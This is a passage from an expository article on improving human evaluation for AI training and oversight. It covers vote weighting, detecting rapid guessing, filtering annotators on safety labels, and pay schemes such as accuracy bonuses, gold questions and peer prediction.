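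Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption, and it often fails in oversight. People who read the same fluent but false explanation tend to make the same mistake. If six evaluators always make the same mistakes, their six votes carry no more information than one, but the formula counts all six.

### How much weight effort deserves

An effort signal, such as time spent, that correlates at 0.3 with accuracy justifies only small differences in weight. Suppose evaluators' accuracy averages 75 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. An evaluator who spends one standard deviation more time than average is then likely to be only 0.3 standard deviations, or 2.4 percentage points, more accurate than average.

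| Evaluator | Accuracy predicted from time | Weight | Accuracy if time were a perfect guide | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average in time | 77.4% | 1.23 | 83% | 1.59 |
| Average | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |
| One standard deviation below | 72.6% | 0.97 | 67% | 0.71 |

With weights this close together, effort would rarely change the verdict of three evaluators. Two colleagues who were each two standard deviations below the average time (weight 0.86 each) would still outvote someone two standard deviations above it (weight 1.37). The weights would mostly break ties. If an organisation instead weighted votes by minutes spent, an evaluator who took three times as long as each of two colleagues would outvote them both.

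People's scores on a few gold questions can predict their accuracy as well as such a signal. With the same spread of accuracy, scores on just three gold questions would also correlate at about 0.3 with true accuracy, and scores on 20 would correlate at about 0.64. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that past accuracy was also a much better guide than deliberation time for forecasters.

However, the formula can give too much weight to evaluators with short records. Someone who answers three out of three gold questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 100 percent and gets an infinite weight, but an evaluator whose true accuracy is 60 percent will do this about one time in five. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler rule that uses measured accuracy minus one half as the weight. This limits each person's weight to 0.5, but the rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding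 expert.

They also describe a Bayesian rule, which starts from an assumption about how accurate people tend to be. If it assumes every level of accuracy is equally likely, a person's weight is ln((right answers + 1)/(wrong answers + 1)). Someone with three right answers out of three gets a weight of 1.39, and someone with 30 out of 30 gets 3.43.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each evaluator's accuracy without any known answers:

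1. Take the majority answer on each item as the provisional truth.
2. For each evaluator, count how often she gives each answer when the provisional truth is "yes" and when it is "no". The resulting table is her confusion matrix.
3. Use everyone's confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the majority answers, until the numbers settle.

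A confusion matrix contains more information than a single accuracy figure. The user who approves every command when one in a hundred is dangerous is 99 percent accurate, which would give him a weight of 4.60. But his confusion matrix shows that he approves dangerous commands at the same rate as safe ones, so his approval gets a weight of zero.

Agreement between evaluators can be used to estimate their accuracy, because two good evaluators agree more often than two poor ones. Suppose three evaluators do better than chance and make independent mistakes, and each is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. The first agrees with each of the others on 58 percent of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52 percent. For any pair with accuracies p₁ and p₂, 2 × agreement − 1 equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), which is 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three pairs. For the first evaluator, (2p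 − 1)² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16/0.04, or 0.64, so she is 90 percent accurate. The other two are each 60 percent accurate.

Shared mistakes can reverse the result. If the two weaker evaluators usually accept the same false claims, they might agree with each other 90 percent of the time even though each is right only 60 percent of the time. The same calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 95 percent for each of them and 59 percent for the best evaluator, so a method based on agreement would give her almost no influence.

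The method also needs many items that several people have judged. When each item gets only one judgment and the evaluators are new, effort may be the only available evidence of judgment quality.

### What a speed filter gains

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 labels, 100 careless and 900 careful. Half of the careless labels and 90 percent of the careful ones are right, so 86 percent are right overall. A speed cut-off removes 80 percent of the careless labels and 5 percent of the careful ones. That leaves 20 careless and 855 careful labels, of which 89 percent are right.

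The gain depends heavily on how many labels were careless to begin with.

| Careless labels | Accuracy before | Labels left | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.2% | 935 | 89.8% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 875 | 89.1% |
| 30% | 78.0% | 725 | 86.7% |

With 2 percent careless labels, the filter discards 65 labels, 49 of them careful, for a gain of 0.6 points.

Even with 10 percent careless labels, about 80 of the 125 discarded labels were right. If several people judged each item, the organisation could keep the fast labels and give them less weight. Because fast labels are right 64 percent of the time, each should get a weight of 0.59, a little over a quarter of the 2.10 for other labels.

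Strict filters can make results worse by leaving too few votes to combine. When Goyal and colleagues raised the estimated quality a label needed to count, accuracy eventually fell. More web pages had no label above the cut-off, so the system had to rely on their single best label. Combining all the labels with suitable weights worked better.

### Rapid guessing on tests

Test researchers have worked for nearly three decades on detecting answers that are too fast to be genuine. When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some of them answer before they could have read the question. Steven Wise and colleagues found rapid guesses throughout such tests that were right about as often as random answers.

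Response-time effort is the share of items on which a person took at least a minimum time. Someone who rushes through 9 of 60 items scores 0.85. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) describes a rule that treats people as engaged if they score above 0.9.

Everything depends on the minimum time, which researchers can set in several ways.

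| Method | How it sets the minimum time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Same number of seconds for every item | Ignores how much there is to read |
| Normative | A share of the item's average time, often 10 percent | Misses slower guesses |
| Visual | The low point between two peaks in the item's response times | Quick items may have only one peak |
| Accuracy-based | The time at which answers start to beat chance | Needs known answers |
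| Mixture model | Fits separate curves to guesses and real attempts, and cuts between them | Needs a lot of data per item |

*Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses the 10 percent rule, which flags a response as a guess if it takes less than 10 percent of the item's average time, and caps the cutoff at 10 seconds. The cutoff is 4 seconds for an item that averages 40 seconds, and 10 seconds for any item that averages 100 seconds or more. This rule catches only some of the guesses but seldom flags a real attempt. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* notes that researchers can also use 15 or 20 percent, which catches more guesses but also flags more real attempts.

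An organisation can't use the accuracy-based method for preference labels, because there are no known answers. It would have to rely on the times alone, or on a pilot that measures how long people need to read the text.

No time threshold perfectly separates guesses from real attempts, because some guesses are slow and some real attempts are fast. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, tested five methods on simulated answers, so they knew which ones were guesses. In one set of simulations, 10 percent of answers were guesses that typically took 0.09 seconds, while real attempts took about 1.8 seconds. The best method, a mixture model, identified 83 percent of the guesses and flagged almost no real attempts. When guesses typically took two thirds of a second, the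 mixture model identified only a third of them, and even the best possible cut-off would have identified less than half.

The 80 percent in the worked example is therefore realistic only if evaluators produce careless labels much faster than careful ones. A filter that removed a third of the careless labels and hardly any careful ones would raise accuracy from 86 to about 87 percent.

Some methods detect rapid guessing when none has occurred. In simulations without rapid guesses, the accuracy-based method still set a threshold for 14 percent of the items. Nearly all of these were at least medium in difficulty, where real attempts may do little better than chance. Hard oversight tasks could cause the same problem.

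Researchers have found it better to filter individual answers than to adjust for a person's overall effort. In simulations by Welling and colleagues, treating rapid guesses as missing answers largely corrected comparisons between groups, but adjusting for each person's overall effort was not enough. Wise and DeMars introduced a scoring model of this kind in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006). Filtering individual answers also suits the dialogue-labelling job, where many workers submitted both suspicious and normal labels.

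### Fast experts, easy items and minority views

A speed filter can remove good judgments along with bad ones. In *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?*, researchers looked for a minimum time on each of 11 items. They found a possible cut-off for only two, which would have flagged one person on one item and eight on the other. On most of the items, a fair proportion of very fast answers were right. Experienced crowd workers were likewise faster than newcomers and just as accurate.

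People also judge easy items quickly. If a developer removes the fastest preference labels, it may lose many of the pairs in which one response was clearly better. The reward model would then learn mostly from close calls, where people disagree more.

Filters can also affect some groups more than others. Welling and colleagues cite research on the PISA school assessment, in which boys guessed rapidly more often than girls of the same ability. Accounting for this guessing shifted the gap between boys and girls in boys' favour, by up to 36 percent of a standard deviation in mathematics and 40 percent in science. There is good reason to remove guesses from a maths test because it has right answers, but removing one group's fast preference labels would also change whose preferences the AI system learns.

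Methods based on agreement can discount a minority's views even if everyone is careful. Suppose 30 percent of annotators consider a certain kind of joke harmful and the rest do not. If the data contain many such jokes, the Dawid-Skene method will rate the minority as less accurate and give their votes less weight, although the disagreement is about values.

### More valid or only different?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much a filter can change safety labels. They used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement.

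Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Annotators whose ratings varied less within themes counted as more consistent. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five people and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful.

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. However, its appendix lists 17 flips (11 percent of prompts) when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators and another 11 flips when they came from the less consistent half, for a total of 28 (18.7 percent). The 18.6 percent figure may therefore combine the two comparisons, and the filter itself may have flipped closer to 11 percent of verdicts.

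The filtered verdicts may be more valid, because some ratings were clearly unreliable. One annotator scored a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a nearly identical request in different words at 0. When people rated two prompts with the same meaning, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of pairs.

But ratings that vary within a theme can also reflect careful judgment, because PluriHarms contains both mild and severe prompts on similar subjects. Someone who gives 20 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 90 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90. The filter may have selected stricter people instead of more reliable ones, which could help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

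Filtering can also easily reverse the majority verdict on a borderline prompt. If 52 of 100 annotators call a prompt harmful, removing five more from that side than from the other reverses the verdict. Removing the same number of annotators at random would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

The filter probably didn't exclude any demographic group disproportionately, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted inconsistency. The filter could still remove a point of view, because the less consistent annotators were also more permissive.

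The study therefore shows that the verdicts changed, but not that they improved. To show an improvement, researchers would need a standard other than the ratings, such as experts' assessments of whether answering each prompt would help someone cause harm. Ghafouri and colleagues do not determine whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

### Effort compared with other criteria

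Effort is the cheapest of the available criteria, but it often has the weakest link to accuracy.

| Criterion | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A record of times or actions | People who work slowly and get it wrong |
| Accuracy on gold questions | Items with known answers | Mistakes on kinds of items the gold questions don't cover |
| Consistency on repeated items | The same person judging some items twice | People who make the same mistake both times |
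| Agreement with others | Several people judging the same items | Mistakes that most people share |

Gold questions are the best choice where reliable answers exist, since they measure accuracy directly, but they give only a rough estimate. For someone who is right 80 percent of the time, a score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A score that precise can distinguish a good evaluator from someone who is guessing, but it can't reliably rank two good evaluators.

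When there is no known answer, as with preferences, repeating items is a better test than measuring variation within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 repeats per person. They calculate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. They also found inconsistent ratings among people who had passed attention checks, so repeats can reveal problems that measures of effort miss.

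### Using effort to choose items for a second look

An effort signal too weak to justify discarding a label can still help an organisation decide which items to check again. If the flag is mistaken, the organisation collects one extra judgment instead of losing a good label. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend flagging unusually fast annotations and reviewing them before excluding any annotator.

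In the 1,000-label example, the 125 fast labels contain about 45 of the 140 errors, while a random 125 would contain about 18. Suppose careful evaluators, who are right 90 percent of the time, relabel the items.

| What the organisation does | Items with a label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 86.0% |
| Discards the 125 fast labels | 875 | 89.1% |
| Replaces 125 random labels | 1,000 | 86.5% |
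| Replaces the 125 fast labels | 1,000 | 89.2% |

Replacing the fast labels gives about the same accuracy as discarding them and keeps every item in the data.

Goyal and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulation. Their system requested each new label for the web page whose current label seemed least reliable, based on workers' behaviour. Accuracy rose steadily as labels came in. When the system went through the pages in a fixed order, accuracy fluctuated before eventually rising.

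Reviewers can also recheck judgments that took an evaluator unusually long, since these often concern hard items. Filtering means treating either fast or slow judgments as bad, but both can be worth checking.

The second evaluator should judge the item without seeing the first label, to avoid the deference that Huang and colleagues saw in their pilot. An organisation should also recheck some labels at random, because the speed cut-off misses about 95 of the 140 errors in this example.

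## Should evaluators be paid for effort?

Rechecking suspicious judgments costs money, so an organisation might prefer to pay evaluators in a way that makes them careful from the start. Larger rewards often make people work longer. Whether their judgments improve depends on whether extra work helps with the task, and on what the organisation pays for.

### What large bonuses buy

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi bonuses for solving short puzzles that many people get wrong. The students first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions about a different kind of puzzle for a bonus. In randomly chosen sessions, a right answer could earn $130, more than the students' median monthly income of about $120. In the other sessions, it could earn $1.30.

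In one puzzle, 1 percent of the women screened for breast cancer have it. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. A woman who tests positive has about an 8 percent chance of having cancer, but the students' answers tended to be much higher.

| Puzzle | Extra time with the $130 bonus | Right answers for $1.30 | Right answers for $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
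| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Probability puzzle in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| Probability puzzle in numbers of people | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Logic puzzle about coloured cards | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Same logic puzzle about under-age drinking | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The results rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points on the two abstract puzzles, but not useful gains on the two in a more familiar form. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. The large bonus made them take 24 percent longer, but the number influenced their answers just as much.

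Enke and colleagues think that most of these puzzles require looking at the problem in the right way, and that extra effort doesn't easily lead people to do so. The Cognitive Reflection Test is different because people can easily disprove the tempting answer once they check it. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The 68 experts who forecast the results, a mix of researchers and students, expected a larger effect from the money than the study found. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter between the small bonus and the large one.

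*High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with 55 people. People tend to act when they might win something and hold back when they might lose something, even when the opposite would be better. Higher stakes slowed participants' responses but did not reduce this bias.

Money helps more when a task mainly requires attention. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, but rewards often improved memory, clerical work and some kinds of judgment. In one experiment, people had to remember which noun went with each digit. They recalled 55 percent of the nouns worth 5 cents and 18 percent of those worth 1 cent, and their pupils widened more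 for the 5-cent nouns, a sign of greater effort.

Performance pay can affect even closely related tasks differently. In another experiment from the review, people studied 28 procedures that an auditor might look for in a company. Those who earned money for each right answer worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 procedures, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but the gap was smaller when people only had to recognise the procedures on a list (16.3 compared with 15.8).

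Rewards can also make judgments worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a formula for predicting from grades which students had won honours, and told them it was right 70 percent of the time and hard to beat. People with no reward for accuracy got 66 percent of the predictions right, while those who could earn 10 cents per prediction got 63 percent right because they abandoned the formula more often. Evaluators with a reliable AI assistant might make the same mistake if a bonus encourages them to overrule it. But the difference in accuracy was small, and Camerer and Hogarth recommend trying to replicate findings of this kind.

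### Tasks where bonuses work

People do some tasks better when offered more money, and finding errors in a document is one of them. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, gave workers on Mechanical Turk an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted typos. All workers could earn 50 cents, and some were offered another dollar if they found at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers had found. Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't.

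Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more typos. Ho and colleagues suggest these workers tried harder because they feared the requester would reject poor work and pay nothing. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. So a flat payment can already reward quality if people believe they may lose the job for careless work.

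The conditional bonus was cheaper, however. It brought the average cost per worker to $0.97, while the unconditional one brought it to $1.50. Compared with paying only the basic 50 cents, an organisation would pay about 36 cents for each additional typo found with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks, using time as a sign of effort. They call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by working harder.

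| Task | Link between time and quality without a bonus | Effect of an accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 0.42 more typos per extra minute | More typos found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 0.17 more right answers per extra minute | More right answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear link | No clear improvement |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear link | No clear improvement |

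People transcribed 95.2 percent of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4 percent of the spoken words right, but bonuses for reaching 80, 85 or 90 percent made no clear difference. Some words were probably too hard to make out however carefully they listened. Trying harder may also not help evaluators who lack the knowledge to recognise an error in an AI-written report. The specialists who checked technical claims for Huang and colleagues did poorly even though their full pay depended on hidden tests.

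Ho and colleagues recommend a pilot with fixed pay before offering a bonus. If evaluators who take longer do better work, a bonus may be worthwhile. This test is inexpensive, but it compares different evaluators, so the result also reflects differences in skill. A more reliable pilot would offer the bonus to a random half of the evaluators and compare their accuracy with the others'. An error-time curve could also show how much extra time reduces errors.

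The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact standard for earning it. Bonuses of 5 cents had little effect on how many typos workers found, while each additional dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more. Workers improved by similar amounts whether they had to find 25 or 75 percent of the typos others found, although the result for 25 percent was less certain. Requiring 100 percent brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

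Larger bonuses eventually stop helping. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither effort nor quality. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base payment, so people may already have been doing their best. But when the bonus changed between two tasks, workers put in more effort and did better work if it went up, and put in less effort and did worse work if it went down. An organisation that offers a temporary bonus could therefore get less careful work after it ends.

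### More work instead of better work

Higher pay can increase the amount of work people do without improving its quality. Ho and colleagues report that Mason and Watts found in 2009 that better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them better. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes a talk by Watts on what appears to be the same research, in which people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. Those who earned more stayed longer, but their accuracy did not measurably improve, and people who did the job badly produced more bad work. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, a larger experiment, also found that performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work.

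The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for one part of a job can harm another. Suppose an evaluator spends t₁ minutes writing an explanation and t₂ minutes checking sources. The organisation can measure the explanation but not the checking. If she finds both activities equally tiring, a simple version of their model gives her a payoff of

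wage + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the extra pay she earns from another minute of each activity, and C is the cost to her of the total time. Another minute adds the same amount to C whichever activity she spends it on, so she will do both only if b₁ and b₂ are equal. Since nobody can measure the checking, b₂ is zero, and any positive b₁ leads her to spend all her time on writing. If b₁ is zero too, she loses nothing by dividing her time as the organisation asks. A fixed wage can then be the best contract, even though the organisation can measure part of the work well.

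Real evaluators usually care about more than money, so they are unlikely to stop checking altogether, but shifting some of their time away from checking can also do harm. Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes for a report and needs an average of five minutes to find an error when there is one. With eight minutes of checking, she catches 80 percent of errors, according to the search formula. If a bonus for longer explanations leads her to spend four of those minutes writing instead, she catches 55 percent. Her records look better because her total time stays the same and her explanations get longer.

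Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of teachers. If a school pays them according to test scores, they may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure. Piece rates (pay for each unit produced) can similarly lead factory workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

One remedy is to divide the work between evaluators by how easily it can be measured. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers do best by giving the most measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the others to someone with weaker incentives. An organisation could pay one evaluator a bonus for correctly checking the figures in an AI-written report, and pay another a salary to judge its reasoning. This works only if the two parts don't depend on each other, and someone who judges the reasoning may need to know which figures are wrong.

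### Four ways to pay

Requesters on Mechanical Turk usually pay per item. This makes budgeting easy and rewards people who have become fast through practice, but it also rewards rushing and is unfair to people whose items are hard. At 40 cents per claim, someone who needs two minutes per claim earns $12 an hour, while someone who needs ten earns $2.40. Evaluators who can choose their items have good reason to leave the hard ones to others.

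Organisations often try to set a fair price by timing a small pilot, but the estimates can be far off. In one job Lim and colleagues cite, a price based on the pilot cost the requester 168 percent more than paying for the actual time would have. In another, workers earned 16 percent less than the intended minimum wage. Lim and colleagues suggest limiting how long workers can look at each item, so that a flat price better matches the time they spend. This might work for photographs, but a limit long enough for a typical legal document would be too short for the hardest ones.

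Hourly pay protects evaluators who get hard items and removes the direct reward for rushing. But slow and careless evaluators earn as much as good ones. Hourly pay also doesn't guarantee enough time for each item. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that companies supplying hourly workers may still give them productivity quotas. An evaluator with a quota has much the same reason to hurry as one who is paid per item.

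An organisation can go further than hourly pay by adding money for logged effort, such as active minutes, pages opened or words written. This can compensate people for hard items when nobody knows the difficulty in advance, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But people then earn more by producing more of whatever the log records. Lim and colleagues warn that paying by completion time encourages people to inflate it, and the next section covers other ways to fake effort. Even honest evaluators may open pages they don't need or spend longer on easy items. Paying for logged effort would also reward slow but poor work, which many people produced in Pei and colleagues' box-drawing study.

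Accuracy bonuses pay for what the organisation wants, and people can earn them without doing unnecessary work. But they can be unfair when some evaluators get harder items. In the invented example, Ana was right on 95 percent of easy claims and 85 percent of hard ones, so under a 90 percent standard she would earn a bonus only for the easy claims. Ho and colleagues' standard was fairer because it compared workers with others who had searched for typos in the same article. An organisation can also assign items at random or set separate standards for different kinds of items.

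Organisations can combine hourly pay with accuracy bonuses. The hourly wage covers the time that hard items take, and a modest bonus gives evaluators a reason to use that time well. But the bonus should reward much of the job. If the bonus depends only on figures that the organisation can check, evaluators may neglect the reasoning.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested two ways of matching pay to the work each item required. Workers drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph, which could have from 1 to 14. The standard scheme paid 16 cents for a photograph with up to 7 faces and 44 cents for one with more. A second scheme paid 4 cents per face, with the total stated in advance. A third advertised only 4 cents per photograph and promised a bonus afterwards for the other faces that workers boxed correctly. The quality score measures how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones,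 with 100 for a perfect match and zero for a missed face.

| Scheme | Quality score | Average time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 73.7 | 183 seconds |
| Pay per face, stated in advance | 69.1 | 227 seconds |
| Small payment, then a bonus per correct face | 59.5 | 243 seconds |
| Standard pay, with feedback on test photographs | 75.5 | 168 seconds |

People took longer but did worse under both schemes that matched pay to the amount of work. One scheme promised a later bonus, and Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers didn't trust the promise. The other stated the price per face in advance, and workers tended to do the best-paid photographs first.

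A separate group of workers did each version of the job, and some people completed far more photographs than others, so a few good or bad workers could account for part of the differences between versions. The study shows that longer working times and pay proportional to the work don't guarantee better results. Because workers in every version earned about the same per face, it doesn't show that fair pay lowers quality in general.

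### Rewarding accuracy with gold questions

The scheme with the best results in the table used visible gold questions. Workers can't tell which questions these are until they have answered them, and then they see their own answer next to the correct one. In the face-labelling job, the feedback listed missed faces, boxes around things that weren't faces, and the accuracy of each box. Visible gold questions can therefore teach evaluators as well as test them, while hidden ones only measure accuracy.

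Hettiachchi and colleagues first made one photograph in every four or five a gold question, then tried testing workers often at the beginning and less often later. Over 100 photographs, the second approach needed 11 gold questions instead of 20 and produced about the same quality. When workers saw gold questions only at the start, their later work got worse, but regular tests kept it steady, perhaps because workers knew another test could come at any time.

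The final version added a running accuracy score, bonuses for good workers and a rule that blocked people who repeatedly failed. It raised the quality score to 79.3 without taking more time than ordinary visible gold. Most of the improvement came on photographs with many faces, which needed the most work. Because the researchers added several features at once, the result doesn't show how much the bonuses contributed. In an earlier comparison, bonuses for good work had no clear advantage over warnings for bad work (74.7 against 75.5).

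A bonus based on a few gold questions gives some evaluators much more reason to improve than others. Suppose an organisation hides ten gold questions among an evaluator's items and pays a $1 bonus for at least eight right answers.

| True accuracy | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% |

An evaluator who works harder and goes from 80 to 90 percent accuracy earns 25 cents more on average, compared with 11 cents for going from 50 to 60 percent and 6 cents for going from 90 to 95 percent. Paying 10 cents for each right answer would reward each additional point of accuracy equally, but someone who guessed would still earn 50 cents on average. The organisation could instead pay only for right answers beyond the five expected from guessing.

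Strict standards may mainly change who stays in the job, as Hata and colleagues found. This can help an organisation that has plenty of applicants, but not one that needs the few people who know a subject.

Gold questions also take work to create, and they can become known. With visible gold, workers learn which items were tests, and Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers can use browser tools to alert others. The organisation therefore has to replace the questions regularly. It also has to correct faulty ones, because evaluators learn any mistakes in the answer key from visible gold. However, evaluators who see the answers can report such mistakes.

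For preference labels, an organisation can plant a clear factual error in a copy of a good chatbot answer. A bonus for choosing the correct version encourages evaluators to look for factual errors. Their choices don't show whether they judge tone or usefulness well, and the bonus may lead them to give those qualities less attention, as the multitask result predicts. A bonus for gold questions on matters of taste would pay evaluators for guessing the preferences of whoever wrote the answer key.

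An organisation with few gold questions can test only some evaluators and estimate the others' accuracy from how often they agree with the tested ones. Suppose a tested evaluator is 90 percent accurate, and an untested colleague agrees with her on 74 percent of their shared items. The colleague's estimated accuracy is then 80 percent, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Shared mistakes would make this estimate too high, as with other estimates based on agreement.

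### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays evaluators without checking their answers against known ones. The simplest version pays two evaluators whenever they give the same answer. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca point out that the best strategy is then for everyone to give the same answer to every item without doing the work. For example, evaluators who all approve every command from an AI agent would always get paid.

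Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this problem by subtracting the agreement that people would reach without looking at the items. A simple version works as follows:

1. Give two evaluators some items in common and some that only one of them sees.
2. Add one point each time they give the same answer to a shared item.
3. For each shared item, compare one evaluator's answer to an unshared item with the other's answer to a different item. Subtract one point if these answers match.
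4. Pay each evaluator in proportion to the points.

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half the items, and both evaluators are right 80 percent of the time. On a shared item, they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree with probability 0.68. On different items, they agree half the time by chance. They therefore earn an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points per shared item.

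| First evaluator | Second evaluator | Same answer, shared item | Same answer, different items | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 90% accurate | 80% accurate | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Guesses | 80% accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | Always says "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An evaluator who improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy raises her average from 0.18 to 0.24 points. Someone who guesses or always gives the same answer earns nothing.

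The reward also has to cover the cost of the work. Suppose careful reading costs an evaluator 9 cents' worth of time per item and raises her accuracy from 50 to 80 percent. If her partner is 80 percent accurate, a point must be worth more than 50 cents. If her partner is 60 percent accurate, careful reading earns only 0.06 points more than guessing on average, and a point must be worth more than $1.50. If her partner guesses, careful reading earns nothing extra.

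Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest answers form a Nash equilibrium, so no evaluator can do better by changing their behaviour if no one else changes theirs. No other equilibrium in their model pays more. Everyone guessing can also be an equilibrium, but it pays nothing. If each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted evaluator who answers honestly and does better than chance, full effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium. Nobody has to know who the trusted evaluators are.

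The payments are noisy, though. Over 20 shared items, there is about an 18 percent chance that an evaluator who is 80 percent accurate would earn less than someone who guesses, if both have partners who are 80 percent accurate. Over 100 items, the chance is about 3 percent. Averaging the deduction over many pairs of different items reduces the noise. Points can also be negative, and an organisation usually can't make evaluators pay money back. It can add a fixed amount to everyone's pay, but that costs more. In *High-Effort Crowds*, Zhang and Schoenebeck instead study tournaments, in which evaluators compete for payments that are never negative.

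The reward is very small when errors are rare. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, two evaluators who are 80 percent accurate on both safe and dangerous commands earn only 0.007 points per shared item, about 1/25 of what they would earn on a balanced set. Most of their agreement then occurs because nearly every command is safe, and the method subtracts that agreement. An organisation would have to make each point worth considerably more or add more dangerous commands.

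Shared mistakes are a more basic problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that people who make no effort do no better than random guessing and so can't coordinate on anything in the items, but real evaluators can. Suppose two people always choose the longer of two chatbot answers, and A is longer in half the pairs. They agree on every pair they both judge, and their choices on different pairs match half the time, so they earn 0.50 points. Two honest readers who are 80 percent accurate earn 0.18. Evaluators can end up choosing by length without talking to each other, because length is easy to see.

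Deliberate collusion works the same way. Evaluators could agree to answer "yes" whenever a text has an even number of words, which would also earn them 0.50 points and give the organisation no information. Assigning partners at random makes private arrangements harder, but it doesn't stop evaluators from using a rule that most of them know or would think of by themselves.

Occasional checks by a trusted person may not be enough to remove this advantage. Suppose the longer answer is right 55 percent of the time. When scored against a trusted evaluator who is always right, people who always choose the longer answer earn 0.05 points, while readers who are 80 percent accurate earn 0.30. If all comparisons count equally, more than half of the items would need a trusted check for a group of honest readers to earn more than a group that always chose the longer answer. If only one item in ten were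 checked, each check would have to count about twelve times as much as an ordinary comparison.

Paying for agreement can also cost the best evaluator money, because someone who reports an error that most people miss will probably disagree with her partner. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that each item has a right answer. If it were applied to preference labels, people with unusual but sincere preferences would earn less than people with common ones.

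Despite these problems, paying people according to their peers' answers has improved accuracy in experiments. Ho and colleagues' bonus for finding typos depended on what other workers had found. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw, compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers in the control group got 2.08 answers right on average. Two schemes raised this by almost half an answer, according to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other was a version of the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of others' answers.

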